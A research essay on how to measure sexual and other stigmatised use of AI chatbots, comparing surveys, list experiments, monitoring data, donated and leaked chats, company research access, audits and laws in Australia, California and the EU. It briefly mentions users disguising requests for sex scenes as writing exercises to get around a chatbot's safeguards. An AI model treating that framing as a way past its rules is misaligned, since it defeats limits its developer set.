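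People who fear being judged for using AI have some reason to. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the designs. In one experiment, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone. In another, 1,215 people rated fictional employees and judged those who got help from AI to be lazier and less competent than those who got help from a person or no help.

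The penalty depended on who was judging and on the task. When 1,718 people played hiring managers, those who never used AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In a final experiment with 1,006 people, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that suited AI. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, the host suggested that workers might exaggerate their AI use if their employers wanted them to use it, and Imas agreed that context matters.

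People sometimes tell researchers what they hide from their bosses. *Unequal causes and consequences of AI use* cites a survey of more than 48,000 employees in which 57% admitted disguising their use of AI.

### Would a direct question about sex run low?

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three motives for it: fear of punishment, fear of other people's judgement, and reluctance to admit something to oneself. An anonymous survey reduces the two fears if respondents trust it, but does little about the reluctance. A man who doesn't like to think of his nightly chats with a fictional character as sexual may deny sexual use even on a form that nobody can trace to him.

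Bursztyn and colleagues reviewed studies that compared people's answers with records of what they had done. False denials were far more common than false confessions for behaviour that people disapprove of. In a study of businesses in Uganda, 85% of tax evaders denied evading tax. If sexual use of chatbots follows this pattern, a direct survey will usually underestimate it.

The bias isn't always so large. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry About Sensitivity Bias*, analysed 30 years of research using list experiments, a method explained below, and found that the bias was often less than 10 percentage points. But a bias that small could still hide a rare behaviour completely. If 5% of adults had sexual conversations with chatbots and all of them denied it, the bias would be only five points.

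When a behaviour is very rare, a few false "yes" answers can make a survey's estimate too high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 respondents use a chatbot for sex and half of them deny it. If 2% of the other 980 tick "yes" by mistake or as a joke, that adds about 20 false cases to the ten honest ones. The survey would then report a rate of about 3% instead of the true 2%.

### Hiding the answer in a count

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive fact about themselves without stating it directly. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group gets a list of harmless statements, and the other gets the same list plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many of the statements are true of them, so someone who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three. Because the groups are otherwise alike, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom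 the sensitive statement is true.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method in a survey of 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. Their harmless statements included having received a top mark and planning to take summer courses. The group with only these statements had an average count of 1.821. Another group, which also saw a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, averaged 2.058. The estimated share of cheaters is therefore

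2.058 − 1.821 = 0.237, or 23.7%

When Nguyen and Goto put the question directly to the students who had seen only the harmless statements, 9.6% admitted to cheating.

The method fails if the sensitive statement changes how people answer the harmless ones. It also doesn't protect someone for whom every statement is true, because the highest possible count reveals that the sensitive statement is true of them. Nguyen and Goto therefore included one harmless statement that they expected most students to reject.

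The main disadvantage of the list experiment is imprecision. Its estimate of 23.7% has a standard error, a measure of random error, of 6.8 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 10% to 37%. The direct question, which 457 students were asked, had a standard error of about 1.4 points. The list experiment would have needed more than 20,000 students to match that. Estimates for small groups can be impossible. Nguyen and Goto put cheating at about 33% among women in their later years of study, 43 points higher than among women in their early years, which implies that about minus 10% of those in their early years had cheated.

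A third group saw a statement about intending to cheat with ChatGPT in future. The list method estimated that 21.6% intended to, and 22.5% said so when asked directly, so students apparently didn't hide their intentions. More than twice as many admitted planning to cheat as admitted having done it. One possible reason is that a university can punish a student for cheating but not for planning to. If so, students hid their past cheating mainly out of fear of punishment, and we can't infer much about adults who are embarrassed by legal erotica from the gap between the list and direct results for past cheating.

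Other studies of AI use that asked indirectly have also been about cheating. Newton (2025), in *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, used a modified list experiment with students in Britain. In a much larger study, more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities answered questions about AI in spring 2024, some of them through an indirect method. At least 9% of those who used AI had used it to cheat, according to Kapoor's interview with Igor Chirikov, one of the researchers. Chirikov called the figures conservative, partly because students had to recognise that what they did wasn't allowed. Asking indirectly can't correct for students who don't realise they broke the rules. A survey on sexual use would have a similar problem, since people may disagree about whether flirting with a chatbot counts.

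A list experiment could measure sexual use only if such use were fairly common. With a design as noisy as Nguyen and Goto's, reducing the standard error to half a percentage point would take about 170,000 people. That might be precise enough to detect a share of 2%, but few academic surveys are that large.

### Letting chance choose the question

In 1965 Stanley Warner proposed another method, called randomised response. Each respondent privately uses a device such as a spinner, which selects one of two opposite statements. With probability *p* it selects "I have had a sexual conversation with a chatbot", and otherwise "I have never had a sexual conversation with a chatbot". The respondent says whether the selected statement is true, without telling the interviewer which one it was.

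People who have had such a conversation answer "yes" when they get the first statement, and everyone else answers "yes" when they get the second. If *π* is the true share of people who have had one, the share who answer "yes" is

*y* = *pπ* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *π*)

which can be rearranged to give

*π* = (*y* + *p* − 1) / (2*p* − 1)

Suppose *p* is 0.7 and 38% of people answer "yes". Then *π*, the share of people who have had a sexual conversation, is 0.08 divided by 0.4, or 20%. An individual "yes" proves very little, because only about 37% of the people who gave that answer have had one.

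This protection also makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error is about 3.8 points, compared with 1.3 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. Matching that precision would take about nine times as many people. Researchers can improve precision by raising *p*, but this weakens the protection. At *p* = 0.9, the standard error falls to about 1.7 points, but 69% of the people who answer "yes" have had a sexual conversation. At *p* = 0.5, respondents are fully protected, but their answers can't be used to estimate how many have had one.

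The calculation also assumes that people follow the instructions. If one in ten respondents distrusts the device and answers "no" whatever it shows, the share answering "yes" falls from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimate falls by almost half, from 20% to 10.5%. Bursztyn and colleagues warn that list experiments and randomised response sometimes fail to improve accuracy, because they confuse respondents or make a question seem more sensitive.

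Randomised response has no well-known application to chatbots. It would be reasonable for a large survey about a use that many people are likely to deny. But if only 2% of people used chatbots that way, the random error in a sample of 1,000 would be larger than 2%.

### What children type

Recording behaviour avoids the problem of dishonest answers. The largest study of this kind on young people, *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026), analysed what 3,363 American children and teenagers typed into 88 AI apps between January and September 2025. Their parents had installed Aura, a paid monitoring app, and its optional keyboard recorded the children's keystrokes.

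The researchers grouped everything one person typed into one app on one day, which gave them 42,355 "user-app-days". A language model then labelled every theme in each one. The table gives the results for sexual and romantic use.

| Theme | Share of users | Share of user-app-days |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual role-play | 16.2% | 15.1% |
| Romantic role-play | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Sexual questions and requests for explicit material | 15.7% | 3.2% |

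About as many users engaged in sexual role-play as made sexual questions or requests, but they did so more often, on an average of about 12 user-app-days compared with fewer than three. Days with sexual role-play also had among the highest word counts. A day counted as sexual even if most of what the child typed was homework, so the share of messages that were sexual could be lower than the share of days.

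Companion apps such as Character.AI and PolyBuzz had much higher rates than general-purpose apps. Even so, more than 50 participants used ChatGPT for each theme in the study, including sexual role-play, and more than 100 used it for romantic role-play.

Maheux and colleagues think their figures are probably too low. Children could switch off the keyboard before an explicit conversation, and the record would look the same as if they hadn't used a chatbot. The study also missed voice conversations, chatbots in a web browser, and those built into apps such as Snapchat. The researchers add that parents who pay for monitoring probably supervise their children more than most parents do.

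But some parents may buy a monitoring app because they are already worried about their child, which would make the figures too high for children in general. The sample also included only children who used AI apps, so the 16.2% isn't a share of all American children.

The differences by age are even harder to interpret. Sexual role-play appeared on 11% to 19% of user-app-days among children under 12, but sexual and romantic role-play combined came to only 2% to 8% at ages 16 and 17. Parents may be more likely to monitor a young child who takes risks, and older teenagers are better at avoiding monitoring, for example by using a friend's phone. Some of the recorded ages are clearly wrong, since eight records supposedly belong to one-year-olds. A parent or older sibling may also have done some of the typing on a shared tablet.

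Six of the nine researchers work for Aura, which could sell more subscriptions if parents found the results alarming. The raw data are private to protect the children, so outsiders can't easily check the labels. But the researchers tested the model against 360 records that people had labelled, and found substantial agreement.

This method would be hard to use with adults. Parents agreed to Aura's terms on their children's behalf, and an ethics board waived separate consent for the study. Adults would have to install the keyboard themselves, and those who use chatbots for sex would be among the least likely to do so.

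### Browsing panels

Adults are more likely to accept software that records only which websites they visit. Market research companies pay panels of people to install it, and academics can buy or commission the data. A panel could show how many people visited a site such as SpicyChat AI, how long they stayed and whether they came back. Because the data cover many companies' sites, they could also show whether people move to such sites after using ChatGPT less.

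Browsing panels can measure the use of specialised services but not sexual use of general-purpose chatbots, because a visit to ChatGPT doesn't show whether someone wanted a recipe or a sex scene. They also miss anything people do on a device without the panel's software, and switching devices is an easy way to keep a visit private.

Tracking which apps people use has a similar limitation. In earlier research on Aura's users, about 20% of children aged 10 to 12 and 10% of those aged 8 or 9 used AI apps, but these figures don't show what the children did with them.

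### Donated histories

Under European data-protection law, people can demand a copy of the data a company holds about them and then give it to researchers. The 300 participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* donated about 138,000 conversations this way. Each received $5 for the conversations, $2 for completing a survey and up to $5 for other files, so the payments totaled at most $3,600.

Role-play was the main topic of 6.4% of the conversations studied in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 16 times the 0.4% that OpenAI reported for games and role play in 2025. The paper doesn't say how much of the role-play was sexual. Participants treated ChatGPT as a companion in 14.2% of conversations, and more than 40% of those were role-play.

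Part of the difference from OpenAI's figure comes from the study's entry rules, which required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity and so left out people who rarely used ChatGPT. Heavy users also raised the companionship figure. By mid-2025 companionship made up 14.2% of all exchanges combined, but 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges. The model's topic labels were right only 70% of the time in a check of 50 conversations.

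Donated histories have a big advantage over WildChat, whose users knew before typing that others might read their conversations. Most donors wrote theirs before hearing of the study, so it couldn't have influenced what they wrote. But they could still decline to take part or delete embarrassing chats first. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people and 300 donate their histories, of whom 30 have had sexual conversations. The share among all 1,000 could be anything from 3%, if none of the other 700 had, to 73%, if all of them had.

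Donors who choose individual conversations can leave out even more. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, started with 553 conversations that users of Character.AI and Replika had chosen to donate. The researchers then removed very short conversations and role-play unconnected to the user's real identity, which left 145 conversations, including only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI. This was sensible for a study of how chatbots respond to vulnerable people, but the remaining conversations can't be used to estimate how common role-play is.

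Researchers could make donating chat data less embarrassing by giving people a program that labels conversations on their own computers and sends back only the totals. Donors would still have to trust the program, and researchers couldn't read the conversations to check its labels.

### Leaked and accidentally public conversations

In the summer of 2025, people found ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. Users had shared them by link and ticked a box that let search engines find them, often without understanding what the box did. OpenAI then withdrew the option. Hackers and careless companies can expose far more private material, including whole databases.

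One genuine conversation can prove that a use exists or that a safeguard failed. If a company said its chatbot never wrote sexual scenes involving real people, one authentic example would prove it wrong. But even a thousand examples wouldn't show that such scenes were common, because outsiders wouldn't know how many other conversations there were or why these had become public.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations are sexual, and users share one in 100 of their ordinary conversations by link but only one in 1,000 of the sexual ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 950 ordinary ones and five sexual ones become public, so only about 0.5% of the public conversations are sexual. A journalist who searches them for explicit words could find all five and give the impression that sexual use is common.

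A complete stolen database could give a good estimate of sexual, criminal and embarrassing uses of one service, because users didn't choose what went into it. But outsiders usually can't tell whether a stolen database is complete, and the service may be very different from ChatGPT or Claude.

Leaked conversations are the most useful material statistically, but also the hardest to justify using. The users haven't consented to research, and publicity can expose them to blackmail, dismissal or, in some countries, prosecution for their sexuality. Removing usernames doesn't solve this, because the conversations themselves can contain personal data. Participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* revealed such data in 35% of their conversations, and details about family and friends, who may never have used a chatbot, were among the most common kinds.

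Researchers have a case for using leaked conversations that reveal serious harm a company has denied, especially if they can make the point without quoting anyone. Maheux and colleagues published invented messages that imitated what children had typed, which is a reasonable way to present sensitive examples. Curiosity about how much erotica people write is a weaker justification, particularly since researchers can rarely measure that from a leak.

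### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods. The costs are rough judgements.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness | What it measures best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct survey | Low | People deny embarrassing uses | Common uses that cause mild embarrassment, on any product |
| List experiment or randomised response | Moderate to high, because it needs a large sample | Random error, confusion and distrust | Uses that are common but often denied, such as cheating |
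| Keyboard tracking | High | People can switch it off | Children's role-play in apps |
| Browsing panel | High | It doesn't record what people type | Visits to companion and erotica sites |
| Donated histories | Low to moderate | People decline or delete chats | Companionship and health questions on general-purpose chatbots |
| Leaked conversations | Low for researchers, possibly very high for users | Nobody knows how they were selected | Whether a use exists at all |

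Combining a survey with donated histories would help measure sexual use. Researchers could ask a large panel an anonymous question about sexual use and later invite the same people to donate their histories. If those who declined had admitted to more sexual use than those who agreed, the donated histories would probably give too low a figure, and researchers could adjust for this. The adjusted figure would probably still be too low, though by less, because it would miss people who lied in the survey and declined to donate.

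These methods are not much use for measuring serious crime. A fraudster has little reason to install a monitoring keyboard or donate a chat history, and a survey of 1,000 adults might not include one professional scammer. Surveys of victims can detect fraud more easily, because people who have lost money are often willing to say so, but victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the messages that deceived them.

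## What could research access, audits and legal duties add?

Surveys and donated histories miss people who decline to take part. AI companies hold those people's conversations, except deleted ones, so company logs are the best evidence about stigmatized use. Outsiders can learn from the logs if a company gives researchers or auditors access, or if a law requires it to disclose figures.

How much outsiders learn from research access, audits and legal duties depends on who chooses the question, who draws the sample, whether it includes deleted chats and banned accounts, who can remove results, and what happens to a company that gives a false answer. The choice of question matters most for erotica, because the companies' own researchers have rarely asked about it.

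### Three outside studies of Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic began working with three outside groups to study how people use Claude: the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic (2026) believes that no outside group had previously run public, independent studies on an AI company's own usage data.

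Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic Insights answered them for about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic drew the samples for Stanford and Oxford from Claude.ai, and the sample for METR from Claude Code, a coding tool, whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. All three samples left out business plans and the API. The researchers saw only the names, descriptions and sizes of groups of conversations, not the conversations themselves.

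The Stanford lab found that more than half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. In Oxford's early results, warmth from Claude went with positive feelings in users, and refusals went with pushback. METR has preliminarily found that newer models save programmers more time. None of the three studies was about sexual use, and Oxford's questions about feelings came closest to companionship.

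Anthropic chose these groups because they had expertise it lacked, and because it already knew them and trusted them to tolerate a rough first attempt. That is sensible for a pilot, but a scholar of pornography with no ties to the company might find it harder to get access. Anthropic has since invited other researchers to say what they would like to study. A proposal to measure erotica on Claude would be a good test of the programme, especially if Anthropic published the subjects it turned down.

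Anthropic could review the work on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Before handing over the results, it checked every group of conversations and removed or altered some.

| Study | Groups removed or altered | Share of conversations in them |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
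| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Oxford's figures leave out one question whose results Anthropic withheld completely, because it suspected that poor wording had produced misleading groups.

These percentages are low, but erotica could be even rarer. At Stanford's rate, the affected groups would hold about 10,700 of 250,000 conversations. A use that made up 0.5% of the sample would account for only 1,250 conversations, all of which could be in those groups. Where the results showed misuse, Anthropic says it withheld only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards and shared descriptions of what they were trying to do. That distinction is hard to apply to erotica on Claude, which Anthropic forbids. A description of people disguising a request for a sex scene as a writing exercise would reveal both what they wanted and how they tried to get it.

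Anthropic gave its partners a reason for each change and published the same results they received, so other researchers can search those results for sexual content. But nobody outside Anthropic can compare the results with the conversations. Anthropic listed the plans and products it sampled but did not mention deleted chats or banned accounts, and it described no penalty for getting a figure wrong.

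Anthropic also asked a team at Imperial College London to attack the privacy protection. The team had two weeks, the results that Anthropic was about to publish, and $1,000 of credit for using Claude, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user. An attacker with more time might do better, and the results they worked from came from studies of work, feelings and coding. A study of sexual use would need its own test, because identifying even one user could do far more damage.

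### What would an auditor have to re-run?

The pilot let outsiders ask new questions. An audit would instead check an answer that a company had already published, which means repeating the whole process behind it:

1. Compare the number of conversations in the company's log with a separate record, such as the number of tokens its servers produced. A large gap would mean that some traffic never reached the log.
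2. Apply the exclusion rules one at a time and count what each removes.
3. Draw a new random sample from what is left.
4. Run the company's classifier on the new sample, then run it again with a sexual label added.
5. Have people read some of the conversations to find the classifier's mistakes.
6. Recalculate the published percentages, including any weights, aggregation thresholds and added noise.

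The reading takes the most care, because most of it has to cover conversations that the classifier did not flag. Suppose the classifier labels 5,000 of a million conversations as sexual, and readers find that 80% of those labels, or 4,000, are right. The readers then check 2,000 of the other 995,000 conversations and find four sexual ones that the classifier missed. At that rate, it missed about 1,990 in total. The best estimate of the sexual share is therefore 0.6%, while the company would have reported 0.5%.

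An estimate scaled up from only four cases is imprecise, though. Sampling error alone means the true number of missed conversations could be anywhere from about 540 to 5,100, and the share anywhere from 0.45% to 0.91%. To narrow those ranges, an auditor would have to read many thousands of ordinary conversations, intruding slightly on someone's privacy each time.

Practising on public data would reduce the reading but couldn't replace it, because a question that works on WildChat can still fail on Claude, as Anthropic's partners found.

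An auditor cannot re-run an analysis on deleted conversations, but it can check how many there were if the company keeps a count of deletions. The auditor should also choose which months to check, without warning the company. Universities reported more sexual assaults while the government was auditing them and fewer afterwards, and a company that knew the dates of its audit could be careful only in those months. An auditor that the company hires will want to be hired again, so a regulator should appoint the auditor and bill the company.

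### Scoring disclosure

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a simpler check than an audit because it only measures whether companies have published information. The 2025 edition (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41, down from 58 a year earlier, although part of the fall may come from the 55 indicators that were new.

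Five indicators concern usage data, and companies satisfied 25% of them on average. Anthropic satisfied three and OpenAI one, while Google, Meta and xAI satisfied none. Only Writer, which sells to businesses, satisfied all five. OpenAI earned its point for its policy on keeping and deleting data, so it got no credit for telling the public what people do with its models. OpenAI would probably score higher in a new edition, because companies responded to their first scores in August and September 2025, around the time OpenAI published its large usage study and before the Signals series existed.

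A company could get a perfect score on the Index without revealing anything about erotica, because the relevant indicator asks for a representative, anonymised dataset of queries sorted into categories but accepts any set of categories. The Index also depends on companies choosing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% in 2025.

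The non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 documents about 13 organisations for its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*. It found more public information than ever about how people use AI and how AI might affect jobs. Companies also report child sexual abuse material, but the prevalence of other misuse remains unknown. It warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly favour private disclosure.

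### Australia's questions to four companion apps

Australia's eSafety regulator can require companies to answer its questions. It sent notices to Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi on 16 October 2025, and according to eSafety, a company that ignored one risked penalties of up to A$825,000 a day.

The answers showed that none of the four had robust age checks. Chai and Nomi did not say they reported child sexual exploitation material to the police or to NCMEC, and Nomi's penalty for users who repeatedly tried to create it was a seven-day suspension. The table lists the number of user reports each company confirmed worldwide, the size of its safety staff, and the share of Australian children who had ever used its app. The share of children comes from a separate eSafety survey.

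| App | Children who had ever used it | Reports about pornography | Reports about child exploitation | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 3,164 | 1,527 | 37 |
| Chai | 1% | 504 | 8 | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | No rule against it | 47 | 0 |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Character.AI confirmed six times as many reports about pornography as Chai, but about five times as many Australian children had used it. For each percentage point of Australian children who had used the product, Character.AI confirmed 633 reports and Chai 504, a fairly small difference. For child exploitation the gap is still very large, at 305 and 8. This comparison is crude because it divides worldwide reports by usage among Australian children. Character.AI may have more abuse, or its larger staff may confirm more of it.

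These are counts of complaints, and eSafety published no figure for the share of use that was sexual. At least two of the companies may have had a similar figure. Chai said it tracked how often users discussed prohibited topics, and Character.AI said its monitoring included "prevalence testing". eSafety could ask for those results next time. According to its page about the notices, it can also demand regular reports instead of a single answer.

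eSafety did not test whether the answers were true, and it withheld some of them from publication. It does punish companies that answer badly. In 2023 it issued X Corp. with a A$610,500 fine over its response to an earlier notice about child abuse material. But a company that gave a plausible wrong number would probably get away with it.

The notices did change companies' behaviour. Character.AI has since introduced age checks in Australia and removed open-ended chat for under-18s, and Chai has stopped offering free chats there, eSafety reports. Chub AI blocked Australian users altogether. Before that, it showed Australians who searched for certain companions a message ending "Please use a VPN" (software that hides a user's location). Anyone who did so would appear in Chub AI's records as a user from another country, so the figure for Australia could fall to zero even if Australians kept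 using the service.

### What do other laws make companies count?

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027. The only number they must report is how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI laws target companion AI and mental health*. The rest of the report describes their procedures. The office will post the data online, and people can sue a company that injures them by breaking the law, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Text*.

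The law doesn't require companies to report how many users they have, so a company that reports 50,000 referrals could have a million users or a hundred million. The law also doesn't define suicidal ideation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, so a company with a more sensitive detector will report more referrals than one with a less sensitive detector. An earlier version of the bill required regular audits by independent third parties, according to an analysis from the California Legislature, but legislators dropped the requirement.

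SB 243 usefully requires companies to count each referral they make, so the total still includes a referral if the user later deletes the chat or loses the account. Companies could count sexual conversations the same way, by adding one to a running total when each conversation takes place, without recording whose it was.

In September 2026 California's governor signed further child-safety laws, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). One of that year's proposals, SB 1119, again included audits. A committee analysis from the California Legislature (2026) describes annual independent audits of companies' duties to children. Such an audit could show whether a chatbot sends sexual messages to teenagers without producing any figure for adults.

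California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage, so nearly all fraud and all erotica fall far below that threshold. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. No similar provision covers usage reports. General laws against deceiving consumers or investors might apply to a false usage figure, but they rarely punish a company for not publishing one.

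The European Union's AI Act also deals with incidents, requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to tell regulators about serious ones, such as a death or serious injury to someone's health. The EU has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The duty might cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, but it would not cover erotic chats that harmed nobody, however many there were. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires these developers to disclose little to the public.

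Europe's Digital Services Act could be much more useful. It lets approved researchers demand internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks such as harm to children or mental health. The researchers choose the question, a national regulator approves the request, and the platform can ask for changes only on limited grounds, such as security and trade secrets. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers who wanted public data.

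These rights cover only services that the Commission has designated. X is one, so researchers can use the Act to study what Grok posts there. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, well above the threshold for designation. But a designation limited to search might not let researchers study roleplay.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the company behind Character.AI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, monitor harm and keep children away. The commission can demand figures that no company would volunteer, but the public may have to wait for them. A similar inquiry into social media began in December 2020 and produced its report in September 2024.

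None of these laws requires a company to publish what share of its products' use is sexual. SB 243, SB 53 and the AI Act require companies to report incidents or how they respond to them. The Australian notices, the Digital Services Act and the American inquiry can produce figures on use, but only if someone asks for them.

### Reporting in confidence

Aviation encourages people to report their own mistakes by offering them some protection from punishment. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to send these reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration can impose penalties, but generally doesn't for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

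A similar scheme for AI companies could take reports from employees, for example that a manager had removed a sexual label from a set of categories before publication. The dispute over intent lacks evidence of this kind. But anonymity would be much harder to protect than in aviation. Hundreds of thousands of people fly or direct aircraft in the United States, whereas the Anthropic team that studies Claude's effects on society had nine members in late 2025, so removing the name from a report would do little to hide who wrote it.

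Voluntary reports also can't show how common something is, as NASA warns users of its database. To measure sexual use, the companies would have to submit totals in confidence to a neutral body, which would publish only the combined figure. Suppose four companies with equal traffic submitted shares of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 8%. The body would publish an average of 2.65%, and no company would draw headlines for its own share. The company at 8% could work out that the other three averaged about 0.9%, but not what each one had submitted.

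Readers would not know which product to worry about. A company could also submit a false total with little risk unless the body receiving it had the power to check it. Britain's AI Economics Institute could host the scheme.

The table puts the same five questions to the main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Who chooses the question? | Who draws the sample? | Does it cover deleted chats and banned accounts? | Who can remove results? | What follows a false answer? |
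|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Researchers | Anthropic | Anthropic has not said | Anthropic, on four grounds | No stated penalty |
| Audit | The regulator, ideally | The auditor | Only as totals | Nobody, if the law requires publication | Depends on the law behind it |
| Australian notice | eSafety | The company counts for itself | If eSafety asks | eSafety | Possible penalties, but no routine checks |
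| SB 243 | The legislature | The company counts every referral | Yes | No power to remove the count | Possible lawsuits |
| Digital Services Act | Researchers, with a regulator's approval | Depends on the request | Only data that still exist | The platform can contest the request beforehand | Large fines |
| Confidential totals | The neutral body | The company | If the body asks | The neutral body | Nothing, without audits |

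An audit backed by law is the best option in theory, but the auditor needs a published figure to check. Research access is better for finding things that nobody has thought to count.

### Privacy, surveillance and cost

Measuring sexual use could harm the people who engage in it. If a company attached a sexual label to each account, it would create a list that hackers could steal and police or divorce lawyers could demand. A company can measure sexual use without such a list by having a program label a random sample, add up the labels and delete them. SB 243 already forbids identifiers and personal information in the reports it requires, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains.

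Grouped results can harm the people they describe even when they identify nobody. In the pilot, Anthropic passed the grouped results that showed violations of its rules to its Safeguards team, which works against misuse, and it does the same with its own research. That is reasonable for fraud. But an adult who writes erotica with Claude is also breaking Anthropic's rules, though probably not the law, and research meant to describe such people could help the company stop them. Anthropic could keep findings about consenting adults out of enforcement and still pass on anything about children or threats.

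Another worry is that a government that persecutes gay people might want to know how much gay erotica its citizens write. One figure for all lawful sexual use between adults would answer most questions about underreporting, so companies need not publish a breakdown by orientation or fetish, and they should refuse to produce one by country.

Companies also fear that honest reporting will hurt them. In the Australian figures, Character.AI confirmed the most reports of the four apps, while Nomi had no safety staff and almost no reports, so a careless newspaper could call Character.AI the worst and Nomi the best. A company would risk the same treatment if it were the only one to publish its share of sexual use. Regulators could reduce that risk by making all large companies publish on the same day with the same definitions. They could also excuse honest mistakes that a company corrects promptly.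 SB 53 already makes an exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The cost depends on what outsiders ask for. Anthropic called its pilot slow and resource-intensive, and wasn't sure it could support many more studies. Adding one label to a classifier that already runs every month is a much smaller job. Legal review and human checking would cost more than the computing, but they would still be a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

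Nomi had seven employees when it answered the Australian notice, so the same duty would be much harder for it to meet. Exempting small companies would remove that burden, but it would also leave out the apps where sexual use is probably most common. It would be better to require less of them, perhaps the total number of conversations and the percentage that were sexual, reported once a year.

### A minimal disclosure template

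A useful report could fit on one page. The first half would account for every conversation, including those the company left out. The numbers here are an invented example for one chatbot over one month.

| What happened to the conversations | Number |
|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 million |
| Left out: business accounts and other products | 10 million |
| Left out: users who opted out | 15 million |
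| Left out: users under 18 | 4 million |
| Left out: deleted and temporary chats | 9 million |
| Left out: banned or closed accounts | 2 million |
| Remaining | 60 million |

Some conversations, such as a deleted chat from a banned account, fall under two rules. The company should count each one under the first rule that applies, so that the lines add up to the total. It should also break down banned accounts by the reason for the ban.

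The second half would give the shares that usage reports now lack, each with three denominators.

| Kind of use | Share of 60 million conversations | Share of 600 million messages | Share of 15 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Companionship | 1.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Both sexual and companionship | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Prohibited | 0.4% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The line for "both" would let readers add sexual use and companionship together without counting erotic roleplay twice. The company would publish its definitions and its classifier's error rates beside the table.

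With both halves, readers can test how much the exclusions matter. The 0.6% amounts to 360,000 sexual conversations. If people were more likely to delete or hide sexual chats, and 6% of the nine million deleted and temporary chats were sexual, those would add 540,000 and raise the share across both groups to 1.3%. Readers who thought 6% was too high could use another number.

Prohibited use needs the most explanation, because companies prohibit different things. Erotica would count as prohibited on Claude and as ordinary use on an app that sells it. Each company should mark which sexual uses its rules forbid, and give separate figures for fraud, hacking, sexual images of real people made without their consent, and sexual material involving children. The figures for crime would cover only what the classifier found.
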